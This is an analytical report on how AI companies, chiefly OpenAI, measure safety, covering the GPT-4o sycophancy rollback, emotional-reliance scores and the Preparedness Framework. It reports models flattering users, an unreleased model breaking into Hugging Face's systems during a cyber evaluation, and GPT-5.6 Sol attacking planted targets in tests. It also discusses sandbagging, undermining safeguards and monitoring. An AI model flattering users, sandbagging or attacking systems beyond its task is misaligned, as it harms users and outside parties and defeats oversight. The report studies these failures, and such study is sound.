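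OpenAI had some reason to trust its numbers. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) notes that models often seem odd and that it can be very hard to say what is wrong with them. He estimates that OpenAI checks hundreds of signals before a release, nearly all of which would have looked good, and he thinks researchers and engineers are strongly inclined to trust measurements over gut feeling. In its account, OpenAI does not say how often its testers had raised similar doubts about updates that turned out well, so outsiders cannot judge how much weight the testers' impressions deserved.

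OpenAI made a similar choice after the problem became public. It went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG, which it described as more balanced. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding. GG was presumably less sycophantic than HH, but OpenAI had again put measured gains ahead of fixing a known fault for which it had no release test.

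### How flattery and dependence got scores

OpenAI first published sycophancy scores with its next major model, GPT-5. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test that rates how sycophantic a model's answers are in conversations resembling real ones, with lower scores being better. GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its slower reasoning model 0.040. In early trials with real users, sycophancy was 69 per cent less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users and 75 per cent less common among paying users.

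OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5. Goodhart's law therefore applies to this score too, since the model may have learned to avoid only the kinds of flattery it detects. Experts cited by Georgetown Law warn that models could develop subtler flattery. The trials are better evidence because they used live conversations, but a grader could still miss the same kinds of flattery that the score misses.

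In August 2025 OpenAI called emotional dependency particularly hard to measure, partly because it seemed to be rare, but by October it had a test. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an update to ChatGPT that the company worked on with more than 170 mental health experts. It reports scores for "emotional reliance", which measure the share of answers that comply with OpenAI's policy on unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. A second new test covered users with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and the update raised that score from 0.273 to 0.926. OpenAI built both tests around cases that its models were handling badly, so low starting scores were expected and do not show how often ChatGPT failed in ordinary use.

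In November, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) listed both tests as part of the standard pre-release safety review. OpenAI later added simulated users who respond to the model over long conversations, and counted every message from the model instead of only the last. The table includes results of this harder test from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and from its *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers the model's August update.

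| Date of report | Emotional-reliance test | Earlier model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Fixed conversations | GPT-5, August version: 0.507 | GPT-5, October version: 0.976 |
| November 2025 | Fixed conversations | GPT-5, October version: 0.986 | GPT-5.1 Instant: 0.945 |
| July 2026 | Simulated users | GPT-5.5: 0.915 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 0.953 |
| August 2026 | Simulated users | GPT-5.5 Instant, June version: 0.989 | GPT-5.6 Sol, August version: 0.961 |

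The scores are comparable only within a row. The same August version of GPT-5 scored 0.507 in October 2025 and 0.688 in November. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reported that the new model had improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in emotional reliance, mental health and self-harm.

Sycophancy has become harder for outsiders to track. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) mentions targeted tests of it, but the contents of the July 2026 system card include no section on it. The card does cover some tests in which a user suggests an answer. These measure whether a monitor reading the model's reasoning can detect the user's influence, not how often the model gives in to it.

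OpenAI has also begun to score compliance with the whole Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 prompts that test 225 of its clauses. An AI grader rates each answer from 1 to 7, and a median rating of 6 or 7 counts as compliant. GPT-4o complied 72 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87 per cent. GPT-5 Thinking scored highest, at 89 per cent, but it was also the grader and may favour answers like its own. The test gives only a rough picture, as Guo and Wolfe acknowledge, because it averages fewer than three prompts per clause and most of them cover simple everyday situations.

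### Whether judgement can now stop a launch

OpenAI's first response, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, promised more evaluations, more user testing before release and greater weight on long-term satisfaction. In its account of 2 May, OpenAI went further and promised to treat problems of personality, reliability and deception as possible reasons to block a launch. It would do so on the basis of imperfect measures or qualitative signals, even when user trials looked good. It also promised to give expert testing more weight in final decisions.

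OpenAI kept its promise to test for sycophancy before release. Outsiders can't easily check its promise about qualitative signals, because a launch that testers stopped would normally leave no system card. The published cards show that OpenAI has released models that scored worse on the new tests. GPT-5.1 Instant did worse than its predecessor on emotional reliance and mental health. On the deliberately difficult emotional-reliance test, the share of answers that broke the policy rose from 1.4 to 5.5 per cent. Early trials with users also suggested that the model did worse on emotional reliance, though with low statistical confidence. OpenAI disclosed the results, promised further work and released the model.

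In August 2026 the conflict was between two kinds of measurement. GPT-5.6 Sol's score for compliant messages in simulated conversations about self-harm fell from 0.967 to 0.901, a statistically significant decline. OpenAI released the model anyway, saying that trials with users had shown no increase in undesirable responses. That is limited reassurance, because OpenAI had explained in November that such responses are too rare for small trials to measure precisely. In its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), OpenAI had already promised to investigate why the two kinds of test disagree. These later trials improved on the trial of HH by looking for harmful answers and not just approval. But OpenAI had again let a favourable trial with users outweigh a warning from another check.

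OpenAI's visible response has therefore been mostly to add metrics, though people's judgement goes into building them. Clinicians advised OpenAI on which interactions should cause concern, and researchers reviewed every prompt in the Model Spec test. Metrics built this way let OpenAI reuse these people's knowledge, but they help only with problems that someone has already thought of. The Model Behavior team's impression was valuable in April 2025 because it concerned a fault that OpenAI had no release test for.

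### Measurement, haste and commercial interest

Georgetown Law gives reasons to suspect that OpenAI rushed the update. The company had dissolved a safety team in May 2024, and nearly half of its researchers working on the safety of highly advanced AI reportedly left in the following months. According to the Financial Times, OpenAI had also substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing about two weeks before the update. Haste could explain why OpenAI had not brought its research on emotional reliance into the release process, and why nobody delayed the launch to investigate the testers' concern. It does not explain why OpenAI trusted one kind of check over another, since the company had run its expert tests and they had produced a warning.

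Commercial interest is a stronger rival explanation. By April 2025, ChatGPT's product team had come to treat the rate at which people returned as an important measure, and HH did well on it. Lambert attributes the model's flattery to errors in training and evaluation, not to a deliberate choice by OpenAI. He also reports that leading people who train models' behaviour at AI companies are not thinking about user retention. He may be right about them, but a company can favour engagement without training for it, by choosing the candidate that brings the most users back.

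The later releases help to separate the explanations. GPT-5 was less flattering than GPT-4o, and some users complained that it was colder and that they had lost a friend. OpenAI had reduced sycophancy once it could measure it, despite the risk of displeasing customers, which suggests that the lack of a measurement had mattered. In October 2025, however, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users, and circulated a goal of raising daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. In November, OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant, which it described as more conversational and which scored worse on emotional reliance. The timing does not prove that the growth target caused the decline, but OpenAI knew about the decline when it released the model. A score makes a goal harder to overlook, but a company may still put growth first.

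Commercial incentives and trust in measurement worked together in April 2025, because the trial measured users' approval, which OpenAI had a commercial reason to want. That incentive helps to explain why the company was tracking approval before it had a release test for flattery. Its trust in measurement explains why it gave so little weight to the testers' objection.

The model's behavior fits the definition of crowding out better than the staff's does. A new reward for approval appears to have made the model less candid than the previous version, though OpenAI changed several things at once. The expert testers did their unscored work and reported what they found, but the people deciding on the launch gave their findings too little weight.

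## OpenAI's rule that a tracked risk must be measurable

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of its safety policy, made measurability a condition for tracking a risk. It is dated 15 April 2025, nine days before OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update. Under this policy, a risk that OpenAI cannot yet test carries fewer obligations. OpenAI thus came close to announcing that it would give less attention to whatever nobody measured, which no law school or medical practice did.

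### The five criteria

OpenAI fully tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets all five criteria.

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can trace a causal path from the capability to severe harm |
| Measurable | OpenAI can test for capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm |
| Severe | The harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage |
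| Net new | The same people could not cause the harm on that scale, or as cheaply, with the tools of 2021 |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to remedy it |

Under OpenAI's definition, a risk is measurable only if the company can build or adopt "capability evaluations that measure capabilities that closely track the potential for the severe ...". The evaluations must therefore have construct validity. A model's score on a biology quiz would count only if higher scores went with a greater ability to help someone make a weapon. The definition also concerns capabilities, whereas much of alignment concerns what a model tends to do, and a model that is able to deceive its developers may almost never do so.

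Three areas met the criteria in 2025: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research).

### What tracking triggers

Before a release that the framework covers, OpenAI runs automated evaluations in each tracked area and compares the results with levels it chose in advance. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, receives the results and can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for slower work, such as expert testing or laboratory studies. The group also considers how sound the tests were, so its decision does not depend on the score alone. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

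OpenAI sets two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, for example by helping people with only basic training make a known biological weapon. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing the model. A model reaches "Critical" if it creates a new kind of threat, for example by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems without human help. OpenAI then needs safeguards during development too, and must halt further development until it has specified them. OpenAI also promises to publish its test results in each tracked area for major releases.

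### Five areas left for research

Five other areas became "Research Categories". Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. Sandbagging is when a model performs differently in tests than it would in real use. Autonomous replication and adaptation covers surviving, copying itself and resisting shutdown. Undermining safeguards includes deceiving overseers and sabotaging the code that restrains the model. The fifth area is nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI promised to work out how each could lead to severe harm, develop rigorous tests, publish summaries where feasible and hold periodic reviews, but it set no deadlines.

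OpenAI treated these areas this way only partly because they were hard to measure. It said some needed more research before anyone could measure them rigorously, while others caused no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards against tracked risks. It had tracked nuclear weapons since 2023, but now said it could not fully study them outside a classified setting. It had also tracked autonomy, which it now split, keeping self-improvement on the main list and moving the rest to research. Sandbagging and undermining safeguards had never had their own categories, so the new label arguably raised their status.

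A Research Category can still affect a release. If OpenAI finds sandbagging, it may have to assume that the model is more capable than its scores suggest. If a model that has reached High in a tracked area undermines safeguards, OpenAI may have to show that its safeguards would withstand this behaviour. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that cybersecurity is the only tracked area whose High threshold requires safeguards against a misaligned model. Under these rules, some of the concerns that are hardest to measure create binding requirements mainly when a model does well on a test of something else.

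### Why persuasion left the framework

In the first version of the framework, OpenAI (2023) tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, autonomy and weapons. It rated each risk as low, medium, high or critical, and could release a model only if the rating after safeguards was medium or below. A model rated medium on persuasion could write text roughly as persuasive as a typical newspaper opinion piece. A model rated high matched a "country-wide change agent", and a model rated critical could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest.

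Version 2 has no persuasion category, even among the areas for research. OpenAI explained that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as laws on labelling where content comes from. It added that the framework covers only risks that meet its definition of severe harm, and that persuasion did not fit the criteria. It did not say which criterion persuasion failed, or that persuasion was impossible to measure.

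Several of the criteria could have excluded persuasion. An influence campaign might swing an election without killing anyone or causing economic damage on the required scale. Propagandists ran such campaigns long before 2021, so the harm may not be new. Thezvi, who opposed the change, found only one technical reason for it, that the harm was neither instantaneous nor irremediable.

Lack of measurement cannot be the whole explanation, because OpenAI had been rating its models on persuasion. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that recent models had already reached medium risk. But those ratings might have failed the new definition of "measurable". Researchers can show some readers a model's article and others a journalist's, and compare how many change their minds. They have no similar way to test whether a model could transform a country's politics, and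 its success at persuading readers may reveal little about whether it could. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, report that an unnamed safety researcher outside OpenAI thought the change reasonable because persuasion was difficult to evaluate before release and more ambiguous than the risk of a weapons attack. OpenAI's own explanation did not include this argument.

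Some critics suspected commercial motives. Oren Etzioni of TrueMedia, which provides tools against AI-manipulated content, wondered whether OpenAI was chasing revenue with little regard for society. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned of a troubling trend if companies gave risks lower priority just as their models came close to posing them. OpenAI would have had to reduce the persuasion risk before release if a model had been rated one level higher. However, it kept biology and cybersecurity on the list while predicting that its models would soon be dangerous there too, so a wish to avoid obligations would not explain why it dropped persuasion and kept those.

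OpenAI ended the specific test of persuasion before a release, along with the obligations a bad result would have brought, but it kept working on the subject in other ways. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists what would replace the persuasion category: the Model Spec, limits on using ChatGPT and other tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. OpenAI also said it would keep studying how models persuade people and affect their emotional well-being. In 2023 the category had included tests of deception and of social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access or information. OpenAI moved deception to the category for undermining safeguards and social engineering to the one for long-range autonomy.

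### The case for the rule and the case against it

A company can't be held to a threshold that nobody can test. If OpenAI had kept its critical level for persuasion, it could have declared every new model below it, and no employee or outsider could have shown otherwise. A good test gives them evidence they can cite. OpenAI also defends the short list as a matter of priorities. It set a high bar for severe harm so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. One of its safety researchers, Sandhini Agarwal, told Axios that the framework was "not the be-all, end-all of safety at OpenAI".

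Thezvi objects that OpenAI will now defend only against dangers that somebody can describe in detail. The 2023 framework included a continuous search for "unknown unknowns", catastrophic risks that nobody had yet identified. Thezvi argues that under version 2, OpenAI will instead revise its list of tracked risks once such a risk becomes known, which may be too late. Thezvi also disputes that people could reverse the effects of a very persuasive model, since it might persuade them not to try.

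The rule can also prolong the lack of good tests that it responds to. A risk without a good test stays off the tracked list, so no release depends on anyone developing one. The Research Categories are OpenAI's remedy for this, so leaving persuasion out of them is harder to defend than leaving it off the main list. But if persuasion failed the severity requirement rather than the measurability requirement, better tests would not have brought it back.

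Another criticism concerns what OpenAI does after a positive test. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary, argues that the policy is not much of a commitment because it does not state how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. OpenAI promises to choose a way to measure each safeguard and a level the safeguard must reach, but it does not fix those levels in advance. A company can therefore define a danger precisely and still keep wide discretion over how to respond.

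### Harmful manipulation in later frameworks

In May 2026 OpenAI again listed persuasion as a risk, now called "harmful manipulation", in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The framework is meant to meet legal requirements, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It applies alongside the Preparedness Framework but sets a much lower threshold for severe harm, which includes more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage from a single incident.

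OpenAI set out three tiers of capability for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control over a model. It set none for harmful manipulation, and called its approach "exploratory" because the area is so new. It estimates the probability and severity of the other harms, but is still in the early stages of developing a way to assess this one. It also thinks that monitoring models after release may suit many manipulation risks better than testing beforehand. Harmful manipulation is on the list, so severity does not explain the difference in treatment. Difficulty of measurement is a better explanation here than it was in 2025, although OpenAI's preference for monitoring would be a reason to test less even if good tests existed.

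Google DeepMind has gone further with the same risk by adding harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). The category covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026, still includes it among the capability levels for misuse, alongside cyberattacks and weapons.

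Google DeepMind (2026) tests for manipulation in experiments with people. Researchers record participants' attitudes, then randomly assign each person to a comparison group without AI or to one of two groups that use a model. The two model groups differ in whether the steering is explicit. The researchers then measure changes in attitude and observe what participants do. They examine both how effectively a model manipulates people and how prone it is to do so.

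The results may not satisfy OpenAI's definition of "measurable", because changing someone's opinion in an experiment is far less serious than causing severe harm. Google DeepMind calls its manipulation threshold exploratory but, unlike OpenAI, set one while the tests were still immature.

| Framework | Place of persuasion or manipulation | Threshold | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Tracked | Four levels of risk | Tests before release |
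| OpenAI, 2025 | Outside the framework | None | Usage rules and investigations of misuse |
| OpenAI's legal framework, 2026 | Listed | None yet | Mostly monitoring after release |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Listed | An exploratory level | Tests that include experiments with people |

The current version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has a "Tracked Capability Level" for stealth and situational awareness, which overlaps with OpenAI's research areas of sandbagging and undermining safeguards. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new kind of level but says the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders. Tracking a risk does not by itself let anyone else challenge how the company handles it.

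### When tests stop settling the question

Tracking a risk can lead OpenAI to act before it has proof that a model has crossed a threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model, had reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and it imposed stricter controls on work with the model.

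OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the benchmark could not measure any further improvement, OpenAI relied partly on experts for proof. It was also concerned about contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data. It built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and experts examined how Astra performed against a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. On 1 September OpenAI rated Astra Critical, making it the first model to receive that rating.

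Acting on doubt in this way still requires some kind of test. It is meaningful for a company to say it can't rule out a danger only if some result would have ruled it out. Without a test, the same precaution would apply to every model, however weak, and the company would soon ignore it. This is a good argument for requiring measurement, but a crude test is enough if it can rule out the danger in weak models. OpenAI itself accepts that some evaluations can show that a model is below a threshold without being able to show that a model has crossed it. Crude tests of persuasion or sandbagging could rule out those dangers in weak models in the same way.

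Once tests can no longer show that a model is below a threshold, the case for its safety depends on its safeguards. That same month, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Whether that is right depends on how well the safeguards work, which is harder for an outsider to check than a score. OpenAI reports separately on what a model can do and whether the safeguards are adequate, and says this parallels Anthropic's policy.

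Fortune (2026) reports that the 2025 policy had committed OpenAI to pausing development at the Critical threshold. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls. OpenAI said the two-week pause was partly because another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

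### The rewrite of 2026

The Hugging Face incident supports the critics' concern about dangers that nobody expects. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous, and it was not monitoring the model that broke in. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

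On 18 August OpenAI said that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which still dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In 2025 OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical threshold, but it was still rewriting it when it had a model that might already have done so.

Some practices changed before the new text appeared. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes new monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. This requirement depends on a model's general ability, so it applies even if no test has put the model above a threshold for a particular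 danger. OpenAI also began to require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. The five criteria leave out this goal, and the company did not say how much evidence would be enough. The announcement contains nothing about changing the criteria or restoring persuasion.

In September OpenAI still judged Astra by the 2025 thresholds. Late that month, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was working on a framework for the safety documents it thinks companies should have to produce before continuing major training runs. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, arranges safeguards by stage, from containment during research to monitoring after release. This approach can cover behaviour outside the tracked categories.

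The Research Categories have progressed unevenly. OpenAI's legal framework includes sandbagging, evading oversight and acting autonomously in its tiers for loss of control, but OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory too. On nuclear weapons, it largely repeated its 2025 explanation and promised further research. It is unclear who is doing this work. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

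OpenAI has made more visible progress in testing whether models respect restrictions, which is close to the research area of undermining safeguards. In one test, an automatic reviewer blocked an action, and Astra never tried to get around the decision. The other test was prompted by the Hugging Face incident, in which models attacked an outside company's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. Researchers gave models very hard tasks and placed tempting targets nearby, to see whether the models would attack the targets instead of solving the tasks. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56 per cent of the tests and Astra in none. These tests measure a tendency as well as an ability, so a company can score at least part of what the 2025 definition left out. But a model that recognised the targets as a trap would also have left them alone, so the unfinished research on sandbagging matters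 for interpreting the result.

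## What safety researchers at AI companies work on

OpenAI's Research Categories commit the company to studying dangers it cannot yet test for, but set no deadlines. Whether this work happens depends on how researchers spend their time, so crowding out should be easiest to see there. If it is occurring, subjects with good tests should be gaining time and papers at the expense of the rest.

### Two counts of published research

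In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Williams reviewed 80 papers on making AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published the papers between January 2022 and July 2024. Delaney, Guest and Williams read each title and abstract and assigned the paper to whichever of 11 subjects fitted best.

| Subject | Papers | Share |
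|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability (explaining a model from its internal workings) | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 | 13% |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking and honesty (3 papers each) | 6 | 8% |
| Safety by design and unlearning of dangerous knowledge (2 each) | 4 | 5% |
| Deliberately misaligned models built for study | 1 | 1% |
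| Interactions between AI systems, and control of untrusted models | 0 | 0% |

Ease of scoring explains these shares poorly. Human feedback fits the explanation, since the usual method turns people's preferences into a number. But interpretability came second even though researchers have no agreed score for how well someone understands a model. Unlearning produced only two papers, although researchers can test it with a list of questions.

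Delaney and colleagues examined how studying each subject helps a company's reputation, its compliance with regulation and the usefulness of its products. Training on human feedback makes a chatbot less offensive and more helpful, so a company has commercial reasons to study it. They expected little growth in companies' incentives to study safety by design, interactions between AI systems, or deliberately misaligned models.

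Their definition excludes research on systems already in use, so the count can't show whether companies neglect effects on users. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) counted more broadly in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They began with 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, by authors at five companies (the same three plus Meta and Microsoft) and six American universities. A keyword search and then a language model picked out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, which a language model sorted into eight subjects. To avoid double counting, they divided each paper among its authors' institutions. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, they credited the company with half a paper.

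Companies devoted a larger share of their papers to safety and reliability than universities did, about 16 per cent compared with 12 per cent. Strauss and colleagues also searched all the papers for keywords on eight risks and settings that matter once people are using a model. They found these keywords in only 4 per cent of company papers and 6 per cent of university papers. The table gives their counts, with the rate per 1,000 of each group's papers in brackets.

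| Subject of the keywords | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 24 (16) | 28 (8) |
| Medicine | 9 (6) | 53 (15) |
| Finance | 9 (6) | 36 (10) |
| Misinformation | 8 (5) | 53 (15) |
| Disclosure, audits and standards | 7 (5) | 15 (4) |
| Behaviour, including sycophancy, persuasion and addictiveness | 6 (4) | 16 (4) |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 5 (3) | 16 (4) |
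| Copyright | 2 (1) | 3 (1) |

Most of the gap between companies and universities comes from medicine, misinformation and finance. The topics closest to transparency and a model's effect on its users are disclosure and behaviour, and both groups wrote very little about either, at almost the same rates. Universities are an imperfect comparison, though, because academic reviewers can demand scores too.

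The search may also have missed relevant work. Its keywords for behaviour include "sycophancy" and "addictive" but not "loneliness" or "reliance", so it could miss a study like OpenAI's month-long trial of ChatGPT users. Strauss and colleagues found no papers on addiction to AI systems or relationships with them.

Over the five years, company research on alignment and on testing accelerated, while attention to bias declined. The decline in bias research is poor evidence that companies drop what they can't score, because bias has many benchmarks, even if they agree poorly with one another. Research on policy and on risks after release was scarce throughout. This seems to reflect a lack of interest more than displacement by other work, although Strauss and colleagues note that OpenAI's early work addressed the effects of models in use.

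They blame commercial incentives and a philosophy that puts unlikely catastrophes ahead of present harms. Either could produce the same pattern even if there were no benchmarks. They also criticise the testing research for staying within what researchers already know how to measure. When they had two language models sort the testing papers, the models classed only 15 to 35 per cent as dealing substantively with models in use.

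### Work that companies do not publish

A company that publishes fewer papers on a subject may still be researching it. Companies and universities published fewer papers on generative AI in 2024 than in 2023, and the drop was especially steep at Google DeepMind. Strauss and colleagues cite reporting that DeepMind may be holding back research for competitive reasons, and add that it has taken on product work as well as research.

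Companies also keep some subjects more secret than others. Delaney and colleagues point out that companies can publish most interpretability research with little risk, whereas a paper on defences against attack may help attackers. Safety methods that also make a model more capable could help competitors. Interpretability may therefore be a smaller share of the work than its 24 per cent of papers suggests.

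Research on users carries legal risks because a company's records can reveal bias or manipulation to people who might sue it. Companies may still do this research. OpenAI, for instance, was already studying emotional reliance before the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users. A company that studies harm to its users but doesn't publish the results is neglecting transparency, though an outsider counting papers would wrongly conclude that it was ignoring the harm.

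Both counts end before April 2025, and some newer evidence points the other way. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page describes a team that measures how Claude, the company's AI model, affects the way people think, work and relate to one another. In March 2026 Anthropic published a study of what nearly 81,000 users hoped for and feared from AI. The study relied on users' own accounts, so Anthropic was willing to do research on users that can't be reduced to a score. The company has also released data for outside researchers. This is evidence against simple neglect at one company, but not against crowding out, since the team might have been larger if it hadn't competed with scored work.

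Less data is available on staff time than on papers. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on interpretability aimed at immediate safety problems, but a single estimate can't show whether that number is changing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports, among other things, how the company divides its computing power. Such figures could reveal shifts that don't appear in papers, but only if they separated scored safety work from the rest.

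### Ethics staff in companies run by metrics

People who have worked at technology companies describe pressure to meet metrics. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI. Product teams at their companies followed "North Star" metrics, headline figures such as revenue or monthly users, and promotions could depend on them. One interviewee, called Dave in the study, said that quarterly goals got in the way even when people wanted to do a good job. He had been told that if the chief executive had made ethics or fairness a North Star metric, it "would have just changed everything".

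Without such a metric, ethics staff had to justify their work in terms of the existing ones. James, an intern at a company that depended on user engagement, had to look for proof that slowing users down would cost less money than the harm it prevented. He never saw anyone find that proof. When another interviewee recommended tools for checking whether a model treated groups fairly, engineers asked what threshold they had to reach ("Is it 80%? 85%?"), and often there was no clear answer.

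Several interviewees were therefore trying to invent metrics for ethics or fairness. Ali and colleagues object that this took time away from practices likely to make products more responsible. This is close to crowding out in the strict sense, except that the unscored work lost time to the search for metrics rather than to work that already had them.

Ethics staff faced other obstacles besides metrics. Product managers resisted anything that might delay a launch, and ethics staff had no authority to insist. Frequent reorganisations broke up the working relationships they relied on, and James had three bosses in three months. People who raised concerns feared for their careers. A good fairness metric alone would not have solved any of these problems, and managers in a hurry could have ignored it.

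The interviews date from around 2022, and the companies had at least 6,000 employees, far more than OpenAI or Anthropic had then. The interviewers approached more than 150 people, but many declined, often because of confidentiality agreements, so those who spoke may not be typical. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) cites further interviews in which ethics professionals described struggling to persuade product teams and relying on informal ways to win support.

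By 2026 at least one AI company had given a safety goal the kind of official target that Dave had wanted for ethics. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company decided in February that by 1 January 2027 it should become as good at finding jailbreaks as all the participants in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting them. It met the goal on 6 October. The target concerned filters against chemical and biological weapons, where a company can compare two lists of successful attacks, and a similar target for accountability would be much harder to write.

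### Problems that leaders do not recognise

Companies may also neglect a goal because the people in charge do not understand the problem. In 2025 Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and AI safety, distinguished between legible and illegible safety problems. Company leaders and policymakers can understand a legible problem, so they are unlikely to allow a model's release while the problem appears unsolved. They may allow the release despite an illegible problem, which is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot. Researchers and funders are also likely to overlook illegible problems.

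Wei Dai concluded that work on highly legible problems may have little value or even do harm. If leaders will not release a powerful model until someone solves problem A, but have never heard of problem B, then solving A six months sooner brings the release forward by six months. This prevents no harm from A, because the leaders would have waited, and it leaves six months less to discover and solve B. On this argument, the most valuable work is making B legible.

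His examples in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* include the possibility that great power gained through AI will corrupt people, and that AI systems will manipulate people without anyone intending it. Many of the problems are philosophical, and he doubts that even a great effort could explain them all to the people who matter. He suggests it might be more effective to convince leaders that there are probably important problems they cannot see.

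A problem can be legible without being measurable. A company's board can understand the danger of a model helping terrorists without seeing a score, while an improvement in a model's Brier score may mean nothing to it. Measurement can make a problem legible, but so can users' complaints, which made ChatGPT's flattery obvious before OpenAI had a release test for it. Accountability is hard to score, yet any politician understands what it means for a company to answer to nobody. If companies neglect accountability, it is probably not because their leaders don't understand it.

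Wei Dai's argument grew out of his unease at Anthropic's hiring of Carlsmith, who announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that he was joining the company to help design Claude's character and the document that sets out its values. Wei Dai had long wanted more philosophers to work on AI safety, but realised that he really wanted them to work on illegible problems. A model's character can be a legible problem even if nobody can put a number on it, and the hire is evidence that a company will pay for work that is hard to measure.

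Critics replied that leaders do not wait for legible problems to be solved before releasing a model. For example, the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's company xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot, Grok, had called itself "MechaHitler". If leaders would release a model anyway, solving a known problem makes the model safer without bringing the release forward, and the leaders' tolerance for risk matters more than whether they understand the problem. Wei Dai also restated the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's counterargument that work on today's legible problems may build the skills needed for less legible ones.

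OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant knowing that the model had done worse on emotional reliance, but it paused some training in August 2026 when it could not rule out a critical danger from cyberattacks. Wei Dai's argument therefore seems stronger for catastrophic risks, which can make a company wait, than for everyday effects on users.

### Giving research tasks to AI

As AI systems take over more research, the kind of work they do best could become the most common kind at AI companies. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (2026), by the online writer frmsaul, describes using AI to speed up safety research as the companies' main alignment strategy. The easiest tasks to hand over are "number-go-up" tasks, which have a numerical result that anyone can check. Examples include making a model resist jailbreaks and finding a hidden flaw planted in a model. A company can give such a task even to an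 AI system it doesn't trust, because it can check the result.

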